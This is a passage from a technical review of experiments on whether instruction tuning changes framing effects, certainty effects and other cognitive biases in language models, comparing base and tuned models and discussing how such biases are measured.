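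Comparing unrelated models can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave two wordings of a voting problem to 82 models from 11 families. The change in wording affected the families very differently, but the families also differ in size, training data and tuning method, and Wang and Zhang accept that their experiment can't establish how the tuning method influences framing effects.

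A search of preprints from June 2025 to December 2026 found no experiment that gave the gain and loss wordings of one problem to both a base model and its tuned version. The newest test of gain and loss wording, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), found framing gaps of 27 to 79 points, but all six models were tuned. The evidence about tuning therefore comes from experiments on related effects, and its relevance to framing depends on what each experiment varied.

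### The bias score

Researchers who compare base and tuned models usually calculate a bias score. They write a control set of prompts and a treatment set that adds whatever is supposed to cause the bias. In each prompt, one option is the target, which people choose more often in the treatment version. Then:

bias score = (share choosing the target in the treatment prompts) − (share choosing the target in the control prompts)

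A model that chooses the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifts in the same direction as people.

The framing gap has the same form as the bias score. If gain wording is the treatment, loss wording is the control and the sure option is the target, a gap of 50 percentage points is a bias score of 0.50. But the formula does not require the two sets of prompts to describe the same outcomes, and a bias score measures a framing effect only if they do.

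### Three base models and their tuned versions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) provided the first evidence of this kind in *Instructed to Bias*. They compared OpenAI's base GPT-3 with two successors: text-davinci-002, which was instruction-tuned, and text-davinci-003, which had also gone through RLHF. They made the same kind of comparison between T5 and Flan-T5, and between Mistral 7B and Mistral-Instruct.

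They looked for three effects. One was the decoy effect, a shift towards an option after someone adds a similar but worse one. For example, a control prompt offers a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60, and the treatment prompt adds a $438 phone that is also rated 60. Nobody has a reason to buy the third phone, but it makes the second look like good value. In some prompts the decoy was meant to favour the more expensive of the two original products, and in others the cheaper one.

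The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome, which Tversky and Kahneman measured in people with the $30 and $45 gambles.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The control arguments are about invented things, such as "zint" and "thade", and the treatment arguments are about real things, such as diamonds and gems. The score is the increase in correct judgments when common sense supports the correct answer. Valid and invalid arguments get separate scores.

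| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
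| Mistral base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

On the certainty and belief tests, every tuned model scored higher than its base, and ten of those twelve differences were statistically significant. The increase in T5's certainty score, from 0.09 to 0.17, was not significant. The decoy results were less consistent. Flan-T5's score fell when the target was the expensive product, because the model already chose that product in nearly all the control prompts and a decoy could not make it choose the product more often.

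The T5 and Mistral pairs are better evidence about instruction tuning than the GPT-3 models. Google documented how it tuned Flan-T5, and Mistral-Instruct went through instruction tuning alone. OpenAI never published the full details of its models, so text-davinci-002 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways. For the same reason, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning alone caused the most striking change in the table, the certainty score's rise from 0.24 to 0.67 when OpenAI added it. GPT-4, a later model, was less biased than text-davinci-003 when Itzhak and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, with a certainty score of 0.20 compared with 0.43. They could not compare GPT-4 with its base model because OpenAI had not released it.

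### What the certainty test changes

None of these tests measures a framing effect. The decoy test adds an option, the belief test changes what the argument is about, and the certainty test changes the odds between its two versions. The certainty test looks more like framing than the other two because it involves a sure gain and a gamble.

| Prompt | Option A | Option B, the target | Average payout of A | Average payout of B |
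|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | $800 | $750 |
| Treatment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | $3,200 | $3,000 |

Option B pays $3,000 every time in the treatment version but pays nothing three times out of four in the control version. Description invariance is irrelevant to whether someone should treat these two choices alike.

Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both versions, because the control version only divides both chances by four, as with the $30 and $45 gambles. A switch from A to B therefore breaks the theory's cancellation rule. But a model could have a high certainty score without ever responding to a change of wording. A researcher could turn this into a test of framing by describing the control gambles as a two-stage game with the same odds, as Tversky and Kahneman did in their pseudocertainty experiment.

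Later papers cite the result in general terms. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites it as evidence that instruction tuning introduces cognitive biases that base models lack. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously cites it for "certain biases". The experiment didn't test whether instruction tuning increases framing effects, but readers of these citations could easily conclude that this has been shown, since framing is on almost every list of cognitive biases.

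### How a base model can score zero

The base models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that ignores the options can score zero, the same as one that weighs them consistently.

On the decoy test, GPT-3's base model picked the last option almost every time. Itzhak and colleagues used every possible order of the options, so the target came last in half of the control prompts, which had two options, and in a third of the treatment prompts, which had three. A model that always picks the last option would therefore score

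1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17

GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the decoy test. A model that never read the prices would get the same result, so these scores are not clear evidence of mild resistance to decoys. The certainty test has two options in both versions, so the same habit would give 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which is what GPT-3 scored. Itzhak and colleagues reported the habit only for the decoy test, so this explanation of the zero is a plausible guess.

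On the belief test, a model that guesses whether arguments are valid will do equally badly on those about diamonds and those about zint, so it will also score about zero. Accuracy on the logic and bias scores both rose from GPT-3 to its two successors. The bias scores may have risen partly because the models became able to do the task. GPT-4 broke the pattern, judging 84% of the arguments correctly but showing less bias than both tuned successors, with scores of 0.07 for valid arguments and 0.49 for invalid ones.

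Itzhak and colleagues also scored base and tuned models differently. The tuned models wrote an answer, such as "Option 1". The base models tended to generate more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to a fixed list of answers. A base model may assign a high probability to a phrase like "Option 2" whatever the question, so they divided each probability by that of the same phrase after the bare prompt "Answer:".

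Suppose a base model gives "Option 2" a probability of 0.6 and "Option 1" a probability of 0.4 after the full question, but 0.7 and 0.3 after the bare prompt. The corrected scores are 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "Option 2" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "Option 1", so the researchers would record a choice of Option 1, even though the model gave "Option 2" the higher probability after the full question. This correction is a reasonable way to remove a fixed bias toward one answer, but it can change the recorded answer, and the published scores of the tuned models did not include it. In small trials, applying it to tuned models made little difference, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap between base and tuned models.

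Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring 120 base models and their tuned versions in the same way, using the probabilities each model gave to the possible decisions as its next word. For base models, the total probability on valid decisions depended heavily on how the prompt ended. It was about 90% when the prompt ended with an unfinished line of JSON (a data format) with a blank for the decision, but below 10% with looser endings, which left almost nothing to measure. They dropped a pair from a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions.

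The format of a prompt can also change a bias score. In one trial, Itzhak and colleagues began the prompt with a few unrelated questions and answers, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the models the answer format. Without any retraining, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. But the other base models' scores stayed low, and Mistral-Instruct's certainty score also rose with examples, so the examples may have done something besides explaining the format.

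Tuned models also favor options by position. In *CogBias*, three of them chose the first option on 77% to 79% of survey questions, compared with a chance rate of 37%. Tuning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model answers based on content, and a study that reports only bias scores for a base model and a tuned model can't show whether either one did.

A fairer comparison would give both models the same format, balance the order of the options and report how often each model chose each one. It would also include a few trivial questions, such as a choice between a guaranteed $3,000 and a guaranteed $4,000. If the base model can't reliably pick the larger sum, its zero on the harder questions means very little.

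### Swapping the instruction data

The 2024 results suggested that tuning creates biases, but they could also mean that tuning brings out tendencies the base model already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of the base model, the instruction data and chance. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2, used to train the tuned version of OLMo, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. Flan, used to train Flan-T5, contains more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers.

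They then trained each base model on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. The two models trained on Tulu-2 should show similar biases if biases come from the instruction data, while the two versions of OLMo should if biases come from the base model. To allow for chance, they trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which change the starting values of the trained parameters and the order of the examples. This produced 12 models, and they added the developers' own tuned versions of OLMo and T5.

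They measured 32 biases in each model. Two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. The other 30, including framing, came from a benchmark that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) had used to test 20 models. Malberg and colleagues chose these from a chart of 188 known biases, picking ones that management researchers often discuss and that a prompt can test. For each bias, they combined 200 workplace scenarios with five variations, for a total of 30,000 tests. In one scenario, a quality manager at a semiconductor company decides what share of the testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The treatment version of the anchoring test first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, to see whether that number raises the answer.

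The models answer on a seven-point scale or in steps from 0% to 100%, so the benchmark needs a different bias score. In a simplified form, it is:

*m* = *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the control answer, *a*₂ is the treatment answer, and *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes the human direction positive. Answers of 6 and 3 give a score of 0.5 in size. A framing score of 0.5 on this benchmark is therefore not a framing gap of 50 points, and it doesn't come from a choice between a sure option and a gamble. The 2025 paper also defines the framing effect loosely, as reaching different conclusions depending on how information is presented. Messages with different content could fit that definition, so the scores are uncertain evidence about description invariance.

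### Which models resembled each other

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They grouped the points first by base model and then by instruction data, and measured how well separated the groups were. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a single model, it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

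where *a* is the average distance to the other models in its own group and *b* is the average distance to the models in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, distant groups, and a score around 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score, 32 biases | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
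| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

With one average score per bias, grouping by base model worked better, and only that grouping beat chance. With scores from individual scenarios, grouping by instruction data also beat chance, but it remained worse than grouping by base model (0.034 against 0.066). An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without labels put 12 of the 14 with others built from the same base. Six models that other teams had trained from Llama 2 and Mistral, using Tulu-2 or another set of conversations, ShareGPT, followed the same pattern, with silhouette scores of 0.096 by base model and 0.014 by instruction data.

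So the base model mattered more than the choice between these datasets, although a silhouette score of about 0.1 is low. Models that shared a base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so the base model's effect can't be attributed to that text alone.

The framing scores on their own seem to show the pattern much more clearly.

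| Base model | Instruction data | Three seeds | Average | Developers' own tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 | |
| T5 | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | |

Switching datasets changed the average by 0.05 for OLMo and 0.02 for T5, while switching base models changed it by at least 0.36. Every OLMo model in the first two rows scored higher than every T5 model in the last two.

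The order reverses in the last column, where the developers' own Flan-T5 scored 0.44 and the developers' own OLMo scored 0.35. Flan-T5 and the cross-tuned T5 models in the third row share both a base model and a source of instruction data, yet their scores differ by 0.33, nearly as much as the difference between base models. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They checked that their models recovered at least 85% of the improvement in exam scores from the developers' tuning, but that check doesn't cover biases. Across all the biases, the average scores of the re-tuned models correlated with those of the developers' versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the re-tuned models only roughly approximate the developers' versions. For framing,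 how heavily T5 is tuned may matter as much as the choice of base model.

A more basic limitation is that all 14 models were tuned, and Itzhak and colleagues reported no framing score for either base model. Cross-tuning can therefore show how much the choice of instruction dataset matters, but not whether tuning itself raised or lowered the framing score. If Tulu-2 and Flan each added 0.3 to the score of any base model, the tuned models would still differ mainly by base, and the experiment would still find that instruction data makes little difference, even though tuning had caused a large increase.

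### A fall below zero

They did compare base and tuned versions on three older measures, and OLMo did not follow the 2024 pattern. Its score for belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after tuning, but its score on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32 and its certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always push a model towards human biases.

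The base model's certainty score was already zero, so the fall to −0.13 is not a gain in consistency. The tuned model chose the $3,000 option less often when it was guaranteed than when it was a long shot, which breaks the cancellation rule in the opposite direction from people.

The fall also depends on the random seed used in training. When Itzhak and colleagues re-tuned OLMo on the same data with three seeds, the certainty scores were −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, which average about zero. The lowest score alone would have suggested that tuning reverses the human bias, and the highest that tuning produces it. The 2024 experiment tested only one version of each tuned model, so it could not show how much of a difference was due to chance variation between training runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain the certainty score's increase of 0.67 between GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, but it could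 explain T5's increase of 0.08.

### Tuning and the word "no"

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the closest thing to a test of equivalent wording in a base model and its tuned version, which is research on moral advice by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. They gave four chat models and 285 Americans moral dilemmas and cooperation problems, and varied the wording of the questions. The models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite decision, so rewording could reverse their advice. People's answers changed a little with the wording but didn't show this pattern.

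In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat-tuned version had a strong yes–no bias. The base model didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier blamed the bias on tuning a model towards what a company and its users consider good behavior for a chatbot.

This is better evidence about description invariance than the certainty test, because the two questions concern the same decision, but it doesn't test gain and loss wording. The chat models also preferred inaction to action. This is a separate bias and isn't evidence about framing, because it involves different acts.

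Yes–no questions add a further complication. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that each answer combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page, so any of the three could be responsible when rewording a question changes the answer. Huang varied them separately in ten tuned models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a yes–no bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 a preference for whichever answer came last. When Huang replaced the words with letters and balanced the order, the model showed almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna's ordinary yes–no bias was close to zero, but with letters it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict, meaning that it leaned towards approving when the question was about approval and towards opposing when the question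 was about opposition.

Huang tested no base models, so nobody knows what makes up the difference between the Llama versions. Chat tuning may have taught Llama to prefer the word "no", with little effect on how it weighs a dilemma described in different ways. The base model may also have two biases that cancel out, making it appear unbiased.

### Amplifying an effect

Tuning could strengthen a framing effect if the training rewards answers that go along with the frame. RLHF has a convenient mathematical description, which Shapira and colleagues use to explain how it narrows a model's behavior. If training maximizes a reward *r* while a penalty keeps the model close to its base, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where a larger β holds the model closer to the base. For a choice between a sure option and a gamble,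 this means:

tuned log-odds of the sure option = base log-odds + (*r*(sure) − *r*(gamble)) / β

A hypothetical base model takes the sure option 55% of the time under gain wording and 45% under loss wording, a gap of 10 points. If raters like cautious answers to hopeful questions and bold answers to grim ones, so that the last term is +1 under gain wording and −1 under loss wording, the tuned model would take the sure option 77% and 23% of the time, a gap of 54 points. Instruction data could have a similar effect if wording swayed the people who wrote the example answers.

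The 2024 scores and the chat-tuned Llama's results are both consistent with amplification. Centaur and the chat model share a base but differ in their later training, so the Centaur result shows that the kind of tuning mattered a great deal for the yes–no bias. This is compatible with the cross-tuning result, because Tulu-2 and Flan both teach a model to follow instructions and may differ less from each other than chat training does from training on psychology experiments. But it limits how far one can generalize from those two datasets to all tuning.

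### Revealing an effect

A base model might instead have the tendency already but seldom show it, because it seldom treats the prompt as a question to answer. Suppose it responds to the content of the options only some of the time and otherwise answers by position. If the researcher balances the order of the options, then:

observed gap = (share of answers that depend on content) × (gap among those answers)

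If a model shows a 50-point gap between frames when it attends to the content, but does so only a tenth of the time, its measured gap would be 5 points. If tuning makes it attend every time, the measured gap rises to 50, even though the frame affects it no more than before when it attends.

Base Mistral's jump from 0.03 to 0.31 is the best direct evidence for this, though it concerns the certainty effect and only one of the three base models. The scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in the 2025 paper also support it. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Models that can barely use a multiple-choice format would probably show few biases when tested in it, even if they had absorbed biases from their training text. The clustering by base model also fits, but it can't rule out amplification, since tuning could amplify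 different tendencies in different base models.

A better experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the base model enough examples of the format to answer simple questions reliably. If tuning only reveals the effect, the base model should then show about the same framing gap as its tuned version. If tuning amplifies the effect, the base model's gap should still be smaller.

### Reducing an effect

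Tuning might also make models more consistent, for instance because raters reward answers that work through the numbers, but a smaller gap wouldn't prove this had happened. The same imaginary base model has a gap of 10 points. If raters simply prefer caution, and tuning adds 2 to the log-odds of the sure option under both wordings, the model will choose that option 90% and 86% of the time. The gap falls to 4 points because both rates are now closer to 100%, even though the difference in log-odds between the two wordings is unchanged.

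Shapira and colleagues have the largest body of evidence that tuning moves models towards textbook rationality. They compared models' predictions in one-shot, two-player games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The tuned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average and the base models' at 0.28, and the tuned model was closer in 59 of 76 pairs of base and tuned models. But the models were predicting people's choices rather than making their own, and the researchers did not reword the games to see whether the predictions changed. The prompts they labeled "framing" changed the task itself, for example by asking the model to act as an outside observer.

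In the same paper, tuned models predicted people's choices between two lotteries better than their base models did in 62 of 90 pairs. Shapira and colleagues think tuning helps here because human behavior is close enough to the rational standard. But people choosing between lotteries also show the certainty effect, so a model could improve its predictions by learning that bias.

Older work on surveys also counts against the idea that tuning simply makes models more human. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models with changes to survey questions known to shift people's answers. The models generally failed to respond as people do, particularly after RLHF. Models that respond differently from people can still be sensitive to wording. Llama's tendency to answer "no", for example, is a strong reaction to a change that hardly affects people,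 and Cheung told 404 Media that the bias was surprising for that reason.

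## Sure options and gambles in instruction-tuned models

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses a tuned one. Tuned models that answer without a long chain of reasoning usually still favor the sure option when a prompt describes outcomes as lives saved and the gamble when it describes them as deaths. In a test from November 2026, all six such models showed this effect, and five had gaps between the two framings well above the 25 to 30 points usual in people.

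### Early tests on GPT-3 and chatbots

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave the disease problem to a version of GPT-3 they call davinci-002, apparently the instruction-tuned model that Itzhak and colleagues later compared with base GPT-3. They varied the number of people at risk from 60 to 6,000 and the share the sure program would save from 1/6 to 5/6. They also used both orders of the options and both ways of labeling them, for a total of 704 prompts.

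| Share saved by the sure program | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |

When the sure program saved less than half of the people, the gap between the two wordings was close to the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found. When it saved a larger share, GPT-3 mostly gambled under both wordings. Jones and Steinhardt suggested that people might do the same, since a gamble with an 80% chance of saving everyone is not very risky. But prospect theory's 1992 estimates imply that people would take the sure program under gain wording at those odds. A test with only the original one-in-three chance would not have shown this difference.

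Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, also reported a framing effect, but their evidence comes from gambles for money. They gave GPT-3 a dollar version of Kahneman and Tversky's bonus problems. It chose the sure option with a probability of 48% when a $1,000 bonus was followed by a choice involving a possible gain, and 38% when a $2,000 bonus was followed by a choice involving a possible loss. The gap was 10 percentage points, compared with 53 in the original experiment. The drop was much larger in the problems without a bonus, from 72% for a sure gain of $3,000 to 31% for a sure loss of $3,000, but this is a reflection effect rather than a framing effect because the outcomes differ.

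Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the original disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023. They repeated the test in August and added GPT-4. In March, both chatbots chose the sure program under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. ChatGPT-3.5 did so again in August, and so did GPT-4, even though it had calculated that both programs would lead to an average of 200 people saved and 400 deaths. In August, an updated Bard chose the sure program under both wordings.

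Talboy and Fuller recorded only one answer to each version, which is too little to show that the update had made Bard consistent. A model that chose the sure program in 75% of its answers under gain wording and 25% under loss wording would have a framing gap of 50 points, yet a single pair of its answers would match 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75). The loss version also described its programs as the ones given to "a second group of subjects", a strong clue that the question came from an experiment.

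### Six models and four scenarios

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They turned off Gemini's ability to reason before answering.

In the four scenarios, a disease threatens 600 people, a storm threatens 600 units of city equipment, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest, and a reserve fund of $600,000 is at risk. The sure option always saves one third, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is one in three for the people and the equipment. In the prompts for the fund and the forest, it is unknown but "plausibly between 10% and 50%".

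Each run was a new conversation in which the model answered with a single letter, and the options appeared in random order. Every model answered each prompt 30 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. The main comparison covers the four topics, each worded once as a gain and once as a loss, so each model gave 120 answers per frame. The last three columns of the table come from runs in which the models could first read up to two, three or four cards of more information.

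| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

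Without cards, every model showed a large gap in the human direction. The sizes are not strictly comparable with human ones, because each model's 120 answers come from four prompts repeated 30 times rather than from 120 people. GPT-4.1's 38% under loss wording could mean that it gave mixed answers on every topic, or that it nearly always took the sure option on one or two topics and gambled on the rest.

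The sure option's description is also incomplete, as in the original disease problem. DeKay found that completing the descriptions cut the gap in people from about 24 points to 10. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test complete descriptions separately, so the incomplete description may account for some of the 27 to 79 points.

### Mirrored scenarios and paraphrases

The first set of prompts always described the people and the fund in terms of gains, and the equipment and the forest in terms of losses. A model that tended to choose the sure option for lives and money but the gamble for equipment and trees would show a gap between the gain and loss prompts even if wording had no effect on it. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. For the outbreak, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die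 for certain".

Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points in the usual direction in both sets. If the topics alone had produced the gap, it would have changed direction in the mirrored set.

They also used Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the tested models, to write two paraphrases of each original scenario. The paraphrases made small changes to the wording but kept the numbers and the frame. For example, one says that "exactly 200 people will be saved for certain" and the other that "200 people will definitely be saved". Without cards, the gap differed between the three versions by 7 points in the steadiest model and by 50 in the least steady. Each version had 60 answers per frame, so chance could explain the 7-point difference but not the 50-point one.

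Two researchers who each wrote one reasonable version of the prompts could therefore have reported gaps 50 points apart for the same model. Paraphrases also give a better baseline than zero for judging a framing gap. If a model's choices shift by 20 points when an experimenter swaps one gain wording for another, a 20-point shift between gain and loss wording is no evidence that the difference between gains and losses in particular affects its choices.

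### Reading more before choosing

People who consult a model about a decision often supply documents, and many models can look things up. Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether more information weakens the effect of the frame. For each scenario, they wrote seven cards, on cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had a line about each option. The model was given the names of the cards, chose which to read, up to a limit, and then chose an option. It nearly always read as many cards as the limit allowed.

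All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none. Before running most of the experiment, the researchers decided to treat a gap as practically unimportant only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 gaps with cards, only GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two met that standard.

The gaps may have shrunk because the prompt changed rather than because the models became less sensitive to the frame. Without cards, the model answered at once, while with cards it first had to pick some and answer in a second turn. A control condition in which the model picks cards and receives irrelevant text would show how much that change matters.

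The content of the cards also favored the sure option. In the outbreak scenario, the sure program works immediately and has mild, well-known side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects if scaled up. With cards, the models took the sure option in at least 96% of the gain versions, so content favoring it could visibly raise that share only in the loss versions. That would close the gap between the gain and loss versions even if the frame mattered as much as before.

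Gemini's results fit this explanation. Across all versions of the prompts, its gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 points with four cards. But in a regression that measured the effect in odds, loss wording divided the odds of choosing the sure option by about eight in both conditions.

The cards also filled in the missing half of the sure option's description. The worst-case card for the outbreak lists 400 people not saved, and the benefits card lists 200 saved. When the limit was three or four, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of its runs. This information alone might have shrunk the gaps.

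None of these explanations fits GPT-4o-mini. As the limit rose from two cards to four, its gap grew from 36 points to 66 because it took the sure option less often under loss wording (34% of the time, down from 60%). It did this even though most of the additional text counted against the gamble. Qwen3's gap also grew, from 2 points to 10.

With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of at most 2 points on the original prompts, which alone would have suggested that reading two cards removes the framing effect. On the mirrored prompts with two cards, their gaps were 22 and 29 points. Almost all of these gaps came from the outbreak described in deaths, where GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 73% of its runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66%. In every other scenario, both models took it at least 96% of the time.

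Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and the cards to 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions. When students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios. The gap between gain and loss scenarios was −4 points when they opened two or three cards and 6 points when they opened all four, and neither differed clearly from zero.

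These figures do not show that information protects people from framing. The students decided how many cards to open, so those who opened more may differ in interest or patience from those who opened fewer. They always saw the two gain scenarios first and opened all four cards in 54% of those decisions, but in only 34% of the later loss decisions, perhaps because they were tired. They also never saw the mirrored versions, so even the 19-point gap with few cards combines the effects of wording, topic and order. A student could also read one card before deciding whether to open another, whereas the models had to name all their cards in advance.

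### A vote without stated odds

Wang and Zhang found an even larger average shift across their 82 models, but in a problem that doesn't state the risk. Every living person must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, while those who choose B die if too few others choose B. One wording describes what will happen to "you" after each choice, and the other describes what happens to everyone if a majority chooses A or B. Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

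The two wordings give the same rules, except that the second leaves out the case where exactly half choose B. The first states that choosing A guarantees survival and leaves the reader to work out that everyone survives if most people choose B, while the second does the reverse. So the experiment changes which part of the rules is easy to see as well as whose survival the prompt is about.

The missing odds are a bigger obstacle to comparing this result with the disease problem. The danger of choosing B depends on how many other people choose it, and a voter may assume that the others all read the same wording. A voter who expects 10% of people to choose B after the first wording and 60% after the second has a good reason to choose A after the first and B after the second. That is still a strong reaction to wording, but it could come from reasonable beliefs about other voters. Such beliefs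 play no part in the disease problem's choice between 200 certain survivors and a one-in-three gamble.

The differences between model families partly agree with Chandramouli and Gernand's results. The share of answers choosing B rose from 0% to 85% for Llama models, but only from 0% to 37.5% for Gemini models. Llama and Gemini were also at opposite ends of the range for sure options and gambles. In an exploratory comparison, answers with visible reasoning shifted much less than those without it.

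### Famous problems, fixed orders and uniform answers

The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so it is probably in models' training data. This could bias a test in either direction. A model might reproduce the answers that most people gave in 1981, which would create a human-like gap, or it might have learned that the problem is a famous example of irrationality and answer consistently.

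Binz and Schulz showed that a model's correct answer to a famous problem can be weak evidence that it can solve the problem. In a classic logic puzzle, people see cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and must say which ones to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the right answer, A and 7. When the researchers listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it answered A and K.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still gambled after reading the cards when the outbreak was described in deaths. Familiarity with the problem or the explicit mention of deaths might explain this, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither idea. A remembered answer about a disease does not explain the gaps in their other scenarios well. However, all four scenarios use the number 600 and a sure option that keeps one third, so a model could still match them to the original.

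Changing the story, the numbers and the sentence structure together would make a model less likely to recognize the problem. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models several scenarios with the same underlying probabilities, then removed the story and presented the decision as pure mathematics. A design like this can show whether a result depends on the decision itself or on one particular story.

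Wang and Zhang always labeled the safe choice A, so a preference for that letter could hide a framing effect. The DeepSeek models shifted least of all the families, choosing A in 75% of their answers to the first wording and 65% to the second. They may have identified the two wordings as equivalent, or they may partly have been answering by letter. A fixed letter preference can't explain the large shifts in other families, because it could not create a gap on its own when the safe choice was A in both wordings.

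A model's answers can also be so uniform that no effect could appear. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave 14 psychology surveys to text-davinci-003, with about 1,000 runs of each. They could not analyze six of the surveys as planned because at least 99% of the answers to a key question were the same. One of these was Tversky and Kahneman's problem about the jacket and the calculator. In another, the model had to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. It chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs, whether the prize was certain or had a 1% chance of being awarded. Despite this consistency, the model might have changed its answer if the sum had been $5,000.

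### Finding the point where a choice changes

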